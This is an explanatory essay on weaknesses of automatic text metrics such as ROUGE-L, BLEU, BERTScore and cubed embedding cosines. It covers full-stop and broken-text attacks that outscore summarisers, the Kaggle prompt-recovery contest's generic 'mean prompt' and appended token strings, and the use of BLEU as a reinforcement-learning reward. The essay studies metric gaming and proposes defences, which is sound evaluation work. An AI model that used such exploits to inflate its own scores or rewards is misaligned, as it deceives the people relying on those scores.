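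The last row of the table is stronger evidence against ROUGE-L than the empty outputs are. The researchers' system scored 3.2 points higher than the longest human answer, but volunteers who compared the two directly chose the human answer in 68 per cent of 203 ratings and the system's in 14 per cent. Most of the volunteers were computer science students judging subjects they often didn't know, so they may have missed factual errors, but they did notice that one of the two answers tended to drift off topic.

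### Why long answers overlap by chance

In the table of bad answers about the heart, the off-topic sentence scored 0 because the example left out common words. ROUGE-L normally counts them. Take the same reference, "The heart pumps oxygenated blood through arteries to the body", and compare it with "The price of bread rose to the level of last year". Both contain "the", "to" and "the", in that order. With recall and precision weighted equally, ROUGE-L simplifies to

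```
ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)
```

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The bread sentence gets 2 × 3 / (10 + 11) = 0.29. "Blood leaves the heart in arteries" also has three matching words and gets 0.38, so most of the honest answer's score is available to a sentence about bread.

A long answer has much more room for such matches. The program can skip any number of words between one match and the next, so it can match a chain of "the", "is", "of" and "to" through two paragraphs on unrelated subjects. Suppose the reference has 100 words. A 20-word answer needs 12 matching words in the right order to score 0.20, which is more than half its words. A 100-word answer needs 20, or one word in five, and common words alone may supply them. Taking the best score over a dozen references gives an irrelevant answer a dozen chances to produce a long chain of matches.

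Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting off their own system's answers at different points. They also repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original, to see whether length alone could raise the score.

| Average length kept (tokens) | ROUGE-L when cut | ROUGE-L when cut and repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
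| 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Longer answers scored higher throughout, though the gains shrank as length increased. Repetition added less than a point, so the extra words have to be varied to raise the score much. The first 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) are barely enough to begin an explanation, yet they alone scored higher than RAG's complete answers to the same questions.

The same problem had already affected summarising. Researchers had moved from ROUGE recall to ROUGE F1, which balances recall with precision, because they believed it would penalise long summaries. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) found that it does so only beyond about 100 words. Their simplest program picked sentences at random from CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Its summaries had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85 words. The sentences were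 chosen at random at both lengths, so the gain came entirely from length. The summarisers they compared all averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which F1 still rises steeply with length.

*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) reports a similar gap for headlines, where copying the first 18 or so words of a text scores 4.2 ROUGE-1 F1 points higher than copying the usual eight. It recommends publishing each system's average output length and comparing only systems with similar averages.

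Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each system's score by the score of random sentences of the same total length, which changed some rankings. The first three sentences of the article, a common baseline, scored 0.401 with 85 words, while a neural summariser scored 0.392 with 62. After the division, the summariser scored 1.40 and the baseline 1.35.

This correction can be too strong if readers want the extra length. In a small trial, people rated extracts from the start of articles from 1 to 7 for how well they captured the key points. The average rating rose from 4.13 for extracts of up to 50 words to 5.22 for extracts of up to 110 words. Longer summaries usually contain more information, and dividing by a random score can't separate that benefit from chance overlap.

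### Broken summaries and a full stop

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, tried to outscore good summarisers with plainly worse text. For each of 11,490 test articles from the same news collection, their program output fragments of the article, some cut off mid-sentence, together with a string of meaningless symbols. They made two versions with slightly different minimum fragment lengths. METEOR, in the table, is a word-overlap score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word.

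| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Broken text, first version | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Broken text, second version | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

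The broken text scored higher than SimCLS, the best summariser in the comparison, on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but lower on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words. About three quarters of the words in the reference summaries also occur in the articles, so fragments of an article can match many of the words in a reference without forming a summary.

A patient reader could still gather some of the news from the broken text, so it isn't content-free. A single full stop contains no information, though it isn't fluent. Mu and Lim found that, with the standard settings, a full stop had an average BERTScore of about 0.892 against natural sentences. In the table's units that is 89.2, higher than the score for SimCLS or any other summariser they listed.

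They suggest some simple defences, such as rejecting output that contains a series of symbols or checking the grammar before scoring. Their trial of grammar checks on 100 articles was only partly encouraging. The broken text did worst when checked by a program that corrects grammatical errors. But comparing the grammatical structure of each output with that of the reference would have penalised one real summariser, the pointer-generator (0.131), more than the broken text (0.168). SimCLS scored 0.202.

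### Why BERTScore starts so high

BERTScore was an attempt to fix a real fault in word matching. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the former shares the phrase "people like" with the reference and the latter shares only "cars". BERTScore uses a small language model to compute a vector for each word in its context, and then matches each word to the most similar one in the other text:

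```
R = average, over the words of the reference, of the highest cosine with any candidate word
P = average, over the words of the candidate, of the highest cosine with any reference word
BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

The program works with tokens, so it may split a rare word into several pieces. The method partly works as intended. In Caglayan and colleagues' experiment on captions, replacing content words lowered BERTScore more than replacing "a" did, the opposite of what happened with BLEU.

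BERTScore rarely comes near −1, the lowest possible cosine. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note on the method, reports that scores from the large RoBERTa model, the usual choice for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way the model arranges its vectors. If all the vectors share a large component, any two of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) share only their first coordinate, yet their cosine is 0.90. Without that coordinate, it would be 0. Taking the highest of dozens of cosines for each word raises the score further.

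This explains why unrelated sentences score high, but a single full stop scores even higher, as the figures below show. The formula suggests why. Precision is an average over the candidate's tokens, and here the full stop is the only one. Nearly every reference summary also contains a full stop, which is probably a very close match. If precision were 0.97 and recall 0.825, the F1 would be 0.89. BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's brevity penalty to lower the score of such a short text.

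To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues added a rescaling step:

```
rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)
```

They obtained b by averaging the BERTScores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web, so a rescaled score of 0 means no better than an unrelated sentence. The software's description, *bert-score 0.3.13*, shows one example before and after rescaling, 0.959 and 0.759, which implies a b of about 0.83. Applying that value to the summary scores gives:

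| Output | BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.864 | 0.20 |
| SimCLS | 0.889 | 0.34 |
| Full stop | 0.892 | 0.36 |

Rescaling stretches every difference about sixfold, and a reader who sees 0.36 won't take it for a nearly perfect score. But it subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another, so the order can't change and the full stop still comes first. Zhang and colleagues say that rescaling is only for readability and doesn't affect rankings or the correlation with human ratings.

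Caglayan and colleagues used the rescaled version, and their constant sentences still scored well. "A man is working out in front of a group of people" scored 0.500 on the VATEX development videos, compared with 0.605 for a trained system.

### Ranking honest systems

Defenders of these metrics usually argue that they rank whole systems correctly even if they misjudge single texts, and that nobody submits a summariser that outputs only a full stop. There is good evidence for the first argument. Zhang and colleagues tested BLEU and BERTScore on 149 systems that translate between English and seven other languages, in both directions. For 12 of the 14 directions, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of the systems was between 0.947 and 0.995. BERTScore did slightly better in most cases.

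The correlations are far lower on single texts. For short computer-written sentences that people had rated for informativeness, naturalness and quality, *RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 for BLEU and 0.12 to 0.27 for BERTScore. These sentences came from a different task, so averaging doesn't explain the whole gap.

Turkish-to-English was the exception among the translation results, with a correlation of 0.657 for BLEU and only 0.499 for BERTScore. That comparison included just five systems, so one misplaced system could have caused much of the drop.

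The constant captions barely weaken this defence. "A man is playing" scored well below the leading system, and a metric can rank real captioning systems sensibly even if it gives each of them 30 unearned points. The one awkward case was in Japanese, where a constant sentence about a skier scored 16.3 BLEU and a real system that machine-translated English captions scored 12.7. The real system earned some of its points by describing the right picture, but stock phrasing raised BLEU more. The real system scored higher on both ROUGE-L and CIDEr.

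Mu and Lim argue that their program refutes the defence because it is a complete system that writes bad text for every article. It does show that averaging over thousands of articles doesn't remove the problem. But the program was not a genuine attempt at summarising, and Mu and Lim accept that their results don't make existing summarisers less useful in practice, since developers trained most of them to imitate human summaries rather than to raise a score.

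The results for long answers are harder to dismiss because nobody had tried to game ROUGE-L when RAG and BART + DPR went on the leaderboard, and Krishna and colleagues had built their own system in good faith. ROUGE-L still scored that system above human answers that readers strongly preferred. Its answers averaged 187 tokens, while those of a similar earlier system that the researchers could inspect averaged 59 words, so length may explain much of its top ranking.

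The defence therefore depends on the task. A translation has to express what the original says, which limits its wording and length, and honest systems differ mainly in how well they do it. A question like "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, which may share few words. When the best answers overlap little with the references, length and stock phrases can account for much of the difference in scores between honest systems.

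### What trivial baselines reveal

A trivial baseline is the score of an output that makes no attempt at the task. It costs almost nothing to compute, and it gives readers a zero point that the metric lacks. Here are some of the results again as they would look with a baseline beside each one:

| Task and metric | Real output | Its score | Trivial output | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions, BLEU | Strong system | 47.9 | Same caption for all | 30.6 |
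| Video captions, CIDEr | Strong system | 0.78 | Same caption for all | 0.15 |
| Long answers, ROUGE-L | RAG | 14.1 | Question repeated | 16.9 |
| Long answers, ROUGE-L | Krishna and colleagues' system | 23.2 | Question repeated | 16.9 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | First three sentences | 40.1 | Random sentences, same length | 29.6 |
| News summaries, BERTScore | SimCLS | 88.85 | Full stop | about 89.2 |

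The top two rows give a captioning team reason to trust CIDEr more than BLEU on that collection. The ROUGE-L rows would have shown the leaderboard's users that its scores spanned nine points, from RAG to the winner, and that the lowest was below the score for repeating the question. The bottom row would have shown that BERTScore, with these settings, couldn't be used to establish that a summariser was producing summaries.

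Different baselines expose different weaknesses in a metric. A constant sentence shows how much the metric rewards stock phrases, and a copied question shows how much it rewards words taken from the input. A random answer from the training data has the right style and length but the wrong subject. For summaries, the obvious baseline is the whole document. *Klexikon* (2022), which introduces a collection of German Wikipedia articles paired with simpler versions, reports that submitting the full article achieves a ROUGE-1 recall of 77.3 per cent. The full article has poor precision, so F1 exposes the problem, but recall alone would make it look like a success.

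The same idea can test one part of a system. Krishna and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages their program had retrieved with passages chosen at random. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20, and volunteers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. The retrieved passages were making almost no difference, although the original score had made the system look able to find and use information. One likely reason is that at least 81 per cent of the validation questions had a close equivalent in the training data, so the program could often answer from what it had already learned.

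A low baseline score doesn't prove that a metric is safe, because someone looking for a weakness can usually find an output that scores higher than the first trivial one that comes to mind. BERTScore's developers measured a baseline of 0.83 for pairs of random sentences. A full stop scores 0.06 higher, as does the best summariser in Mu and Lim's table.

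## The Kaggle prompt recovery contest and the all-purpose answer

In the spring of 2024, 2,175 teams competed on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests. Researchers had submitted constant captions and copied questions only to test a metric, but these teams had a better reason to look for such answers because they wanted to win. One vague sentence scored about as well as a trained model.

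### The contest

For each item, competitors saw a text and the version that Gemma, a Google language model, had made of it. They had to guess the instruction, or prompt, that Gemma had followed. The organisers released only one example. Roschild.Rui (2024), in *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结(1)*, reproduces the official rules, which describe a test set of more than 1,300 texts. The scoring program used sentence-t5-base, a small neural network, to compute an embedding for the guess and another for the true instruction. It then cubed their cosine similarity:

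```
score = cosine³
```

The cube was meant to reduce the overly high scores that wrong answers get from embeddings. A cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.73, and one of 0.7 becomes 0.34.

Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, scored several guesses for the instruction "Convert this text into a sea shanty":

| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty | 0.97 |
| Convert this text into a shanty | 0.90 |
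| Convert this text into a song | 0.64 |
| Make this text better | 0.62 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics | 0.61 |
| Convert this text into rap format | 0.59 |

The scorer handles a close paraphrase well. But a competitor who worked out that the new text was a song scored only 0.02 higher than one who wrote "Make this text better" without looking at it, and the answer "song lyrics" scored slightly lower.

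### One sentence for every item

Competitors used the term "mean prompt" for a vague instruction that they could submit for every item. The best-known one began "Please improve this text using the writing style with maintaining the original meaning" and went on to ask for a change of tone. It isn't even good English. *Solution Summary*, one competitor's account of the contest, gives its score as 0.63. It also supplies the other figures below, except those for Mixtral and for "Improve the text to this", which come from the same competitor's working notes, *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* (2024) and *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024):

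| Entry | Score during the contest |
|---|---|
| Mixtral, a large language model, with various sets of worked examples | 0.51–0.62 |
| "Improve the text to this" for every item | 0.60 |
| Best model trained further on public data | 0.60 |
| Best model trained further on the competitor's own data | 0.62 |
| Best-known mean prompt for every item | 0.63 |
| Guesses from four trained models, joined together | 0.64 |
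| The same, with the mean prompt added | 0.66 |

The competitor estimated the uncertainty in these scores at around 0.02, so the mean prompt didn't clearly beat the best single models, but it matched them without using the texts.

Other write-ups support this. Roschild.Rui's team had three models that each scored 0.64 or 0.65, and their joined guesses scored 0.67 in the final ranking. One of the three put its guess between the opening and closing words of the mean prompt, so not all of that score came from guessing well. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports a score of 0.657, 0.059 below the top team, so the winner had about 0.716. CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), a partial copy of the final table, lists the runner-up at 0.71 and an entry with 0.63 in 468th place.

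One team submitted the same string of common words for every item and finished 13th. According to its paper, *Prompt Recovery Challenge*, the team used a computer search to make the string as similar as possible to a large set of invented instructions. The team also tried to make use of the texts by sorting instructions into 13 groups and finding a separate string for each. These strings did 1 to 8 per cent better within their own group and 1 to 8 per cent worse outside it. The team could pick the right group about 40 per cent of the time, but it needed 60 per cent for the scores to improve much.

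### Why the middle scores well

Suppose the n true instructions have embeddings v₁ to vₙ, each scaled to length 1, and the average cosine between two of them is c. Their centroid m is the average of all the vectors. Its length and its average cosine with the instructions follow directly:

```
m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

|m|² = average of all products vᵢ·vⱼ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c ≈ c

average cosine of m with vᵢ = (average of vᵢ·m) / |m| = |m|² / |m| = |m| ≈ √c
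```

The 1/n comes from multiplying each vector by itself and hardly matters with 1,300 items. Since c is less than 1, √c is greater than c, so a typical instruction is closer to the centroid than to another instruction. If c is 0.7, a randomly chosen instruction scores about 0.7³ = 0.34, while the centroid scores about (√0.7)³ = 0.59.

As with BERTScore, the vectors have a large part in common. The centroid has only this shared part, while a wrong guess also has a part of its own that points in an irrelevant direction.

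Measurements of the contest's model fit these numbers. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) reports that sentence-t5-base's average embedding over 100,000 Wikipedia sentences had a length of 0.84. That implies a c of 0.71 and a centroid score of 0.59. Instructions for rewriting a text are presumably more alike than Wikipedia sentences, so the contest's centroid may have scored somewhat higher. The score depends heavily on the model. For another small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the length was only 0.19, which gives a centroid score of less than 0.01 on the same sentences.

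The derivation helps a competitor only if some sentence has an embedding near the centroid, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. The scores of 0.60 and 0.63 suggest that several sentences came close. Yüksel found that vague instructions had the highest average similarity to a varied pool of prompts, and that nonsense strings could score higher than any natural sentence.

Suppose a model guesses exactly right with probability q and otherwise does no better than a random instruction. Using the same numbers, its expected score is q + 0.34(1 − q), which exceeds the centroid's 0.59 only when q is above about 37 per cent. Under the plain cosine, q would need to be above 46 per cent, so cubing did favour specific guesses, but not enough to overcome the centroid's advantage.

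### Joined guesses and a meaningless string

Competitors also found that several guesses in one answer scored better than one. *Solution Summary* describes a rise from 0.62 to 0.64 from running the same model four times and joining the results. payanotty (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, suggests a reason. Sentence-t5 averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so joining two guesses is roughly like averaging their embeddings. If it were exactly like that, and c were 0.7, the scores would be:

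| Answer | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right guess joined to the centroid sentence | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Centroid sentence alone | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Wrong guess joined to the centroid sentence | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Four unrelated wrong guesses joined | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One wrong guess | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Adding three more wrong guesses to a wrong guess raises its score by almost half, although they give the reader no useful information. Adding the generic sentence lowers the score by 0.12 when the guess is right and raises it by 0.17 when the guess is wrong, so it raises the average score unless the model is right more than about 59 per cent of the time. Real wrong guesses are often nearly right, which makes the gain smaller. In practice, adding the sentence raised the score by about 0.02.

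The winning team appended a meaningless string to its guesses, and payanotty's slides quote its claim that this raised its score by up to 0.05. The string exploited a marker that the scoring model's software normally adds to the end of each text, which affects every embedding. *StyleRec* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that one fragment of text has nearly the same embedding as the marker. Repeating that fragment makes an answer's embedding more similar to that of every other text. If the string did add the full 0.05, the winner's guesses would have scored about 0.67 without it, the same as those of the silver-medal teams.

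### The scorer or the task

The contest's defenders could blame the task, since several instructions can produce the same rewrite. *Solution Summary* gives the example of a sentence in which "cute" has replaced "beautiful". The instruction may have been to make that specific change, or just to use different words. No model can determine which, so a guess that would have produced the same rewrite can still get a low score.

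Ambiguity also makes some vagueness reasonable. If five instructions are equally likely, an answer somewhere between them has a better expected score than any one of them. But the mean prompt is the same for every text, so it isn't a compromise between the likely instructions for a given one. "Make this text better" also scored 0.62 on the sea shanty, even though there is little doubt about the sea shanty's instruction. Ambiguity therefore helps explain why trained models did poorly, but the crowded embedding space is the reason an answer that ignored the texts did so well.

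Some evidence favours the scorer. According to *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis*, rephrasings that kept the meaning of an instruction always scored above 0.70, well above the mean prompt. The competitor's own model also reached 0.81 on a private test with instructions that GPT-4 had inferred from the texts. Those instructions were therefore probably easier to recover than the contest's, but the result shows that a model can outscore a generic answer when the instructions are recoverable.

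A larger embedding model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Liu and colleagues built their own prompt-recovery test using E5-Mistral, which is much larger than sentence-t5 and doesn't have the quirk. They still cubed the similarity, then multiplied it by 100. When the instruction asked for a mother's style, the wrong guess "a son's style" scored 95. When it asked for a businessman's style, the acceptable answer "more concise and formal" scored 85. When it asked for a doctor's style, a guess about cultural exchange and innovation scored 70. They also searched for a generic prompt to replace a model's worst guesses, which raised the average score by 0.2 points for one model and not at all for another. Because they used it only as a fallback, this doesn't show how well a generic answer would score under E5-Mistral if given for every item.

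### Possible remedies

Research on recovering prompts has continued to use cosine similarity. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024), for example, chose it as the measure that best fits the task's aim. Several changes could make such a score harder to game.

Yüksel proposes a classifier that checks whether an answer is valid English. It would block most nonsense strings, but "Make this text better" would pass.

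A more direct remedy is to subtract the average embedding from every vector before taking the cosine. This removes the part the vectors share, so a random guess would score about 0 on average. A sentence whose embedding is close to the average would be left with a small vector in an arbitrary direction, so it would also score about 0 on average. The average has to be taken over rewriting instructions, because subtracting an average of Wikipedia sentences would leave in what those instructions have in common.

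Ren and colleagues tested this kind of correction for accuracy, but not for resistance to gaming. A version that removes only the component along the average direction clearly improved text classification for 29 of 38 models and clearly harmed it for none. But for sentence-t5-base, plain subtraction made document search worse, and the drop was consistent enough across 182 tasks that it was unlikely to be chance. Search ranks texts by similarity, much as the contest did, so the correction might also have made the contest's scores less accurate.

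Another option leaves the embeddings alone and subtracts the score of a generic answer. Using the same form as BERTScore's rescaling, with s for the guess's score and g for the generic answer's score on the same item:

```
corrected score = (s − g) / (1 − g)
```

With "Make this text better" as the generic answer, the corrected scores for the sea shanty guesses would be 0.92 for "sea shanty", 0.74 for "shanty", 0.04 for "song" and −0.07 for "rap". If the mean prompt's overall score of 0.63 were the zero point, the winner would get about 0.23, which is much more informative than 0.716. But the correction can't change the order of two guesses for the same item, so "Make this text better" would still beat "song lyrics", and an unsure competitor would still benefit from submitting that generic answer.

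To remove that incentive, the correction has to depend on how generic each guess is. A program could score the guess against every instruction in the test set and subtract the average:

```
corrected score = score with the true instruction − average score with all instructions
```

Under this rule, a constant answer gets an overall score of exactly 0, whether it is a polite sentence or a string of nonsense. In the example with c = 0.7, a right guess gets 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 and a random wrong one gets 0. Adding the generic sentence to a right guess lowers its score to 0.88 − 0.52 = 0.36, so hedging no longer helps. The extra calculation takes little compute once the program has the embeddings.

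In document search, some items similarly turn up in the results for too many queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that weighting each item to offset this works better than centring the vectors in matching text with images or other media. This result is encouraging for the second kind of correction, but it doesn't come from a test on written answers. The correction is also unfair when the true instruction is generic. Someone who correctly guesses "Improve this text" would get only about 0.4, because that guess resembles all the other instructions.

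*Solution Summary* suggests replacing similarity with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The scorer would give Gemma the original text and the guessed instruction, and work out how likely Gemma was to produce the actual rewrite:

```
perplexity = exp( −average of log p(next token | original, guess, tokens so far) )
```

If a guess gives the tokens of the rewrite a typical probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If a vaguer guess gives them 1/10, its perplexity is 10, which is worse. Scoring by perplexity deals with the ambiguity because two instructions that would lead to the same rewrite get similar scores, however differently they are worded. "Make this text better" would do badly on the sea shanty, since Gemma would be unlikely to respond to it with a shanty.

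Scoring by perplexity requires a large language model to process every guess, so it is no longer cheap. It may not have suited the contest's data either. *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* notes that Gemma often repeats the instruction in its reply, so the organisers had probably edited the rewrites, and edited text can look unlikely even under the true instruction. Perplexity also creates a new way to cheat. A competitor could paste the whole rewritten text into the guess and tell Gemma to repeat it, which would make the rewrite almost certain. To prevent this, the organisers would have to limit the length of guesses, or try each guess on a second text that Gemma had rewritten under the same instruction.

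## BLEU as a grader and training reward for chat models

The strongest evidence in favour of scorers that need little compute comes from training. In *BLEUBERI* (NeurIPS 2025), Chang, Kim and colleagues trained chat models to raise their BLEU, and the results were close to those of training with a neural scorer of eight billion parameters. This is surprising because reinforcement learning automates the kind of search for overrated text that competitors in the prompt recovery contest did by trial and error, so one would expect such a scorer to do even worse as a training reward than it did in the contest.

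### Agreement with human votes

Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU as a grader. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two language models' answers to a prompt and pick the better one. They left out ties and very short or long texts, sampled 900 of the remaining comparisons, and had nine language models write reference answers to the same prompts. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 comparisons. They graded each pair by taking the answer with the higher BLEU score as the better one.

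They compared BLEU with two reward models and with a rule that always picks the longer answer. A reward model is a neural network trained on many human choices to give any answer a single score without a reference.

| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
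| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results, and its appendices don't show which is correct. BLEU is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance, while the larger one is harder to attribute to chance.

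The length rule is the kind of trivial baseline that the question-answering leaderboard lacked. It ignores the words themselves, yet its agreement is more than three fifths of the way from that of a coin toss to that of BLEU with five references. Length alone can't account for the remaining nine points of BLEU's agreement.

Those nine points depend on good references. When the smallest model wrote the references, BLEU did worse than the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far stronger model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this mismatch in length and BLEU's agreement with people, though the figure is rough because they had only nine reference models. They suggest that unmatched words obscure the differences between two answers.

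The brevity penalty probably contributes too. For answers of 100 and 120 words with equal n-gram precision, a 160-word reference gives penalty factors of 0.55 and 0.72, which puts the longer answer 31 per cent ahead. With a 450-word reference, the factors are 0.030 and 0.064, so the longer answer scores more than twice as high. With references that long, BLEU is close to the length rule. The penalty is still necessary, because neither it nor n-gram precision agreed well with human judgments when Chang and colleagues tried each alone.

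BLEU's accuracy also varied by subject. On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, with Claude's references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and coding and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. A correct mathematical result can take many forms, such as "0.5" and "1/2", which BLEU doesn't match, and an answer with the reference's wording but a wrong number still overlaps with most of the reference. The program that splits texts into words also does badly with equations and with languages written without spaces between words.

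In one of the successful cases, the prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. Like the reference, the answer people preferred had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1. Its BLEU score was 0.18, and the other answer's was 0.10. Both scores are low, but a grader choosing between two answers doesn't need high scores.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched human judgments about as well as BLEU did. This is surprising because ROUGE-L scored a rambling system above human writers on the long-answer leaderboard. One likely reason is that the leaderboard's references came from forum users who took a dozen different approaches, whereas a strong chat model's reference resembles a good chat answer in format and phrasing. The average of BLEU and a reward model also matched human judgments better than either one alone, so their errors must partly differ.

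### Training on 5,000 hard prompts

To use BLEU as a reward, Chang and colleagues chose group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with each other. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, eight in this case.
2. The scorer gives each answer a reward, here its BLEU against the reference.
3. The program works out how far each reward lies from the group's average.
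4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The third step uses this formula:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose four answers score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20. Their advantages are −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Adding 0.30 to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, so GRPO ignores unearned points if every answer to a prompt gets the same number of them. BERTScore's high starting level is harmless for the same reason. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.100, 0.102, 0.104 and 0.110 produce the same advantages as the first set. Training therefore responds to trivial differences in word overlap as strongly as to large ones.

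The researchers started with three base models, which can continue a text but have had little or no training as assistants: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Llama was too weak to start GRPO directly, so they first trained it on 50,000 example answers. From the same pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they kept the 5,000 on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU. Each prompt had a single reference from a public dataset. People wrote 45 per cent of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest.

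The choice of hard prompts mattered a lot. In a smaller test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on 1,000 hard prompts raised the average benchmark score from 34.3 to 45.3, while 1,000 random prompts raised it only to 40.7 and 1,000 easy prompts lowered it slightly, to 33.4. If an answer already resembles its reference, the remaining differences in BLEU may have little to do with quality.

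For comparison, Chang and colleagues ran GRPO on the same 5,000 prompts with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the references word by word. One pass through the prompts takes 1,250 training steps with GRPO and far fewer with supervised training, so they ran a second supervised version for 1,250 steps. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations of two or more turns, and the other benchmarks consist of difficult requests from real users.

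| Model and training | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, before training | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| Supervised, one pass | 67.3 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 72.1 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
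| Developer's own chat version | 78.8 | 37.9 | 17.1 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B**, before training | 61.0 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 49.1 | 30.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 59.6 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 55.5 | 32.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 66.9 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 62.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with reward model | 67.8 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 59.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 64.5 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| Developer's own chat version | 69.8 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 63.0 | 39.6 |
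| **Llama-3.1-8B**, before GRPO | 52.8 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 54.9 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 56.8 | 12.6 | 3.1 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 51.9 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 60.4 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 57.1 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 57.8 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 56.8 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 59.5 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own chat version | 65.7 | 24.9 | 5.8 | 64.2 | 40.1 |

Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU as the reward added 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. On the smaller Qwen model, the gains were 3.7 and 6.1 points, and on Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model. Random rewards didn't meaningfully improve the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains didn't come from the training procedure alone.

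With the same number of training steps, supervised training beat BLEU by 1.2 points on one Qwen model and 3.9 on the other, and came within 0.1 of it on Llama. Supervised training uses the same references and needs no scorer. Chang and colleagues fairly point out that two such different methods can't be compared on strictly equal terms. Still, the table gives stronger support for replacing a reward model with BLEU than for the idea that BLEU makes better use of the references than supervised training does.

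All four benchmarks use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Language-model judges have biases, so the paper also includes two other kinds of evidence.

### Human readers and checked facts

Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, one from the BLEU-trained version and one from the version trained with the reward model. One person found the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other in 52.5 per cent.

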